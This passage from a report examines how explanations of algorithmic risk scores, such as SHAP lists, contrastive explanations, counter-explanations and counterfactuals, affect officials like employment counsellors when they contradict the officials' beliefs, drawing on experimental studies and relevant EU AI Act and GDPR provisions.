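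| De-Arteaga and colleagues, Fogliato and colleagues: Allegheny hotline, real calls | No | No | Investigations, services offered | Workers investigated many high-risk families despite scores that were too low; mistaken marks for mandatory investigation had some influence |
| Grimon and Mills: Colorado child-protection teams, real reports | No | No | Children's hospital visits | 21% fewer admissions for injuries when teams could see a score |

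## Ways to present an explanation that contradicts a belief

An agency that expects its explanations to contradict its officials' beliefs may be able to explain the contradiction better, replace the list of features with something else, show the score without reasons, or treat contradictions as possible faults in the model. Public agencies have tested almost none of these options. Most of the evidence comes from laypeople doing invented tasks online, and none of the experiments below appears to have recorded what participants believed about a feature before they saw an explanation.

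### Four conditions for a useful disagreement

Wan and colleagues argue that showing an official two conflicting views isn't enough, and they propose four conditions that would help the official deal with the conflict, but their experiment didn't test any of them. All the counsellors, in both groups, attended a face-to-face session about the system, so the results can't show whether the session helped.

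One condition is that counsellors understand what the model's explanation is based on. For the 58-year-old graduate, the screen could say that, among past job seekers over 56, graduates stayed unemployed more often than non-graduates. A counsellor could accept this and still believe that graduates generally do well. Wan and colleagues also suggest giving possible reasons for the pattern, which is riskier. The model learned only the pattern, so someone at the agency would have to guess the cause. A counsellor who reads that older graduates hold out for their former salary may assume this about a client who would accept less.

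The model should also take account of the counsellor's view. Counsellors could enter their own estimate before seeing the score, and the model could use it as another feature. This might add information, since the caseworkers in Fribourg predicted the length of unemployment better than the algorithm did. The model could also learn how often counsellors are right about graduates, but it would need at least a year of outcomes. Counsellors who knew that their estimate affected the score might also adjust it to get the rating they wanted.

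Wan and colleagues also want counsellors to be able to negotiate with the model by exchanging arguments and evidence and comparing confidence levels. For example, a counsellor might enter that the graduate is an engineer with two interviews next week and see whether the score changes. The Portuguese counsellors could rerun the model while talking to a client, but only with the features it already used.

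The last condition is feedback on whether the counsellor or the rating was right, which the Portuguese counsellors never received. For graduates, this feedback would arrive slowly and cover few cases. By the earlier rough estimates, the average counsellor overrode only four or five ratings in cases with college on the list. With five overrides, the share that turn out right has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so a counsellor could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Results pooled across a job centre would be more reliable, but even those could mislead, because clients whose "high" rating a counsellor kept may have received more help.

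Feedback may also help less than hoped. *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) cites earlier experiments by Green and Chen in which neither feedback nor explanations improved people's predictions.

### What the counsellor would read

The designs that researchers have tested would show a counsellor very different sentences. The examples below use the invented population from earlier, in which older graduates do worse than older non-graduates.

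| Design | Possible text for the 58-year-old graduate |
|---|---|
| SHAP list | High risk. College education: raises risk. |
| Contrastive explanation | Many counsellors would choose "medium" because she has a degree. The model chose "high" because graduates over 56 have stayed unemployed more often than non-graduates of that age. |
| Counter-explanation | High risk, but the model has no record of what pay she would accept. She may find work sooner if she would take less than before. |
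| Counterfactual explanation | Without a degree, her rating would be "medium". |
| Score alone | High risk. |

### Starting from the likely misconception

People who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened instead of what they expected. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built explanations around this idea in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. They analysed the answers of 628 laypeople in the United States, who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended pilates, and an ordinary explanation listed all the reasons for it. In the contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which might build more muscle, but that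 pilates does more for flexibility.

The researchers predicted the popular choice with a model trained on other laypeople's unaided answers. Participants then did five tasks alone, 14 with help, and another five alone. Those who had seen contrastive explanations did significantly better on the last five than those who had seen ordinary ones, and they were no less accurate while they had help. People seemed to learn less from contrasts with a randomly chosen exercise than from contrasts with the popular one, though the difference was only marginally significant.

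Another group gave their own answer first and then saw it compared with the AI's. Their accuracy and learning did not differ significantly from those of the group that saw the predicted popular choice, but they felt less competent and less in control. An employment service might therefore predict counsellors' views from past overrides, much as Wan and colleagues did with their regression, rather than ask for them in every case.

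This design's main weakness is that it treats the popular view as a mistake. The simulated AI was right in about 71% of tasks. When it was wrong, it recommended the wrong exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose, and the explanation compared this with another wrong answer. Participants who saw predicted choices therefore never saw an explanation that contradicted a correct popular answer. Counsellors will face that situation. At the Portuguese centres without lists, they were much better at choosing which ratings to override for graduates than for other clients, and a persuasive explanation of why "many counsellors" are mistaken might have led them to abandon good overrides.

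### Giving reasons to doubt the score

A counter-explanation gives reasons the model's advice may be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested counter-explanations on laypeople answering school science questions and on doctors diagnosing synthetic patients. Each version of the experiment had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors, who worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw a simulated assistant's advice, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

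Trust strongly affected how doctors used the assistant's advice. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers therefore tried showing counter-explanations only when a participant's trust was above 8. When the participant had first disagreed with the assistant, this reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%, depending on the task. Showing reasons that supported the advice when trust was below 5 raised accuracy by 10% to 19%. Showing either kind of explanation every time worked less well. Always showing supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate, and always showing counter-explanations did harm when laypeople highly trusted an overconfident assistant.

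Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down, because a ten-second pause without any explanation also reduced acceptance of wrong advice in the science task. The main comparisons cover only moments when trust was high or low. Because explanations can change people's trust, the groups being compared at those moments may have contained different kinds of people.

An employment office would struggle to copy this system. Participants learned the right answer immediately, whereas a counsellor has to wait a year to learn it. The researchers also couldn't reliably infer trust from behaviour, so counsellors would have to keep reporting their trust.

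The counter-explanation in the table doesn't depend on measuring trust. The counsellor learns from it which relevant fact the model lacks and can ask the client about that fact, as the most successful counsellor did in the earlier example. A counsellor who already doubts the ratings might instead take it as permission to override all of them. Nobody seems to have tested which reaction is more common among officials.

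### Showing what would change the score

Counterfactual explanations describe changes to a person's record that would reverse the model's prediction. Ibrahim and colleagues compared them with SHAP in an experiment with 559 laypeople. Each participant saw 30 real defendants' records and estimated how likely each defendant was to commit another crime before trial. Some participants saw only the records, others also saw a model's risk scores, and the rest saw the scores with one of four explanations.

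The model predicted better than the participants. The table shows how much of the gap between unaided participants and the model each kind of help closed:

| What participants saw besides the record | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Score alone | 56% |
| Score and all SHAP features | 54% |
| Score and the strongest SHAP feature in each direction | 47% |
| Score and counterfactuals that could change any feature | 45% |
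| Score and counterfactuals limited to three features | 38% |

No explanation significantly improved predictions overall compared with the score alone. But when the model was wrong about a defendant, people who saw the unrestricted counterfactuals predicted better than those who saw only the score, and no other explanation had this advantage. This was one significant result among many comparisons, so it needs replication.

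Ibrahim and colleagues didn't ask participants beforehand how each feature affects risk, but the participants' comments suggest that contradictions were common. Participants criticised the SHAP lists mainly for features they thought were on the wrong side. One person who had seen counterfactuals called the algorithm "off base" because it would have given a defendant a lower score for having more juvenile misdemeanour charges.

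A counterfactual can make a contradiction easier to notice. "Without a degree, her rating would be 'medium'" states the degree's effect more directly than a plus sign next to "college education", but it describes a change that nobody can make. An agency could restrict counterfactuals to things a client can change, such as completing a course. That might help the counsellor plan support, but it wouldn't show that the degree had affected the score.

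### Showing the score without reasons

The Portuguese results give an agency some reason to drop the list altogether, since assessments were more accurate at the centres that showed only the score. Ibrahim and colleagues' results also suggest that the agency would lose little by doing so.

Explanations can also make bad advice more convincing. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some also read a written rationale for each one. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation than those working alone, especially when it was to reject. Adding rationales made evaluators follow the recommendations more often but didn't improve their decisions.

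In a newer version of the study, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. Evaluators who read rationales were more likely to follow wrong advice to reject a proposal and made fewer correct overrides. The 2025 version had found that both groups with AI did better than people working alone, so it is unclear how much harm the rationales did. The evaluators were experienced, but they were screening innovations rather than making decisions as public officials, and advice counted as wrong if an independent expert panel disagreed with it.

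An explanation can also lead to more overrides without making them more accurate. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment by De-Arteaga and others in which people judged from biographies whether someone was a teacher or a professor. They were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when its explanation highlighted words related to gender, such as "he" or "she", than when it highlighted words related to the job, but those overrides were no more accurate.

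Other experiments show what an agency might lose by withholding explanations. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the value of an explanation depends on the task. In one study, 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their accuracy was 48.8%, but their confidence rose.

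A study using questions from a law-school admission test found the opposite. People who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5% of the time, while those who also read a language model's explanation were right 72.5% of the time. The group that read explanations agreed with correct answers more often and corrected more of the wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%). Each group had only 20 people, but the difference was large. The explanations may have helped because participants could check them against the text of the question. A counsellor can likewise check a claim about a client's work history against the client's file, but nothing in the file shows whether a degree raises risk.

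One way is to show officials the facts that the model used without showing whether each one raised or lowered the score. A counsellor could still notice a wrong date of birth or a missing job, but would no longer see that "college education" had raised the score. The drawback is that the explanation would not correct a counsellor's false belief about older graduates. Hiding only the lines that contradict officials' beliefs would be worse, because every list would then appear to support what they already thought.

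Agencies could also let officials choose whether to open the explanation, but officials might then skip it when it would help. In Chan's (2026) *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acting as lenders often overrode an AI when explanations revealed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they still wanted the predictions but avoided the explanations. In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations even when these added to their private information and made their decisions more accurate.

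### Reporting contradictions to the developers

As in the asthma case, a model's developers can find out why a feature moves a score in an unexpected direction more easily than an official with one client can. An agency could add a button that lets officials flag lines of an explanation that seem wrong, and send the flagged cases to the developers. The study did not require training in criminal justice, yet the participant who objected to the juvenile charges noticed the sort of pattern that a developer ought to investigate.

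The developers would first check for wrong data and for misleading comparisons, such as the one that made two past referrals look protective in Colorado. They could then compare predictions with outcomes. Suppose counsellors flag the degree line for 200 older graduates with a predicted risk of 65%, and only 50% of them become long-term unemployed. If the predictions were right, the observed share would have a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, so a 15-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The model may be overstating the risk, or the clients may have done better because the service gave them extra help.

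Reports from officials are a poor guide to how the developers should change the model. Developers can prevent a feature from ever raising the score, which would remove the contradiction about degrees. In the invented population, the best model with that restriction would give all older people the same predicted risk, about 38%. Older graduates would no longer be in the high category, although 65% of them become long-term unemployed. The restriction would also build the officials' belief into the model, and the same kind of restriction would build in a prejudice about foreign nationals.

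Reporting takes counsellors' time, and they will stop doing it if nobody answers. It also does nothing for the client whose case prompted the report. No trial of such a system exists to show how often reports would uncover real faults, so an agency would have to start by counting how many do.

### What EU law requires

Two EU laws limit these choices. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers personal data. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets extra duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. That category probably includes a risk score that determines access to employment support.

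The AI Act has the most detailed rules on what the official must be able to see. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the agency using it to interpret its output, and the supplier must provide instructions that cover its accuracy and limits. Under Article 14, the system must be designed so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

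None of these articles requires a list of features for each client. An agency could argue that a score, good training and clear documentation are enough. A list that officials regularly misread would be harder to defend, because officials have to be able to interpret the output correctly.

These duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed the main deadline for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 without changing the duties themselves. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. Its Article 50 rules, which have applied since August 2026, require that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot, but do not give counsellors a right to reasons for a score. European Parliament Research, in *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in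 October 2026, expects the Act to take full effect in 2028. The 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

The GDPR already gives the affected person some rights. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to an employment service whose counsellors have the final say but almost always keep the model's category.

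In a 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people can ask for an intelligible explanation of how the system actually used their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. This is called a counterfactual explanation.

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a human makes based on a high-risk system's output. Someone significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It is less clear whether the postponement covers this article, which is in a different chapter from the duties on suppliers and agencies.

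An agency that hides the reasons from its counsellors could therefore still have to give some of those reasons to a client. If the 58-year-old graduate then asks why her degree counted against her, her counsellor may not have seen that reason before.
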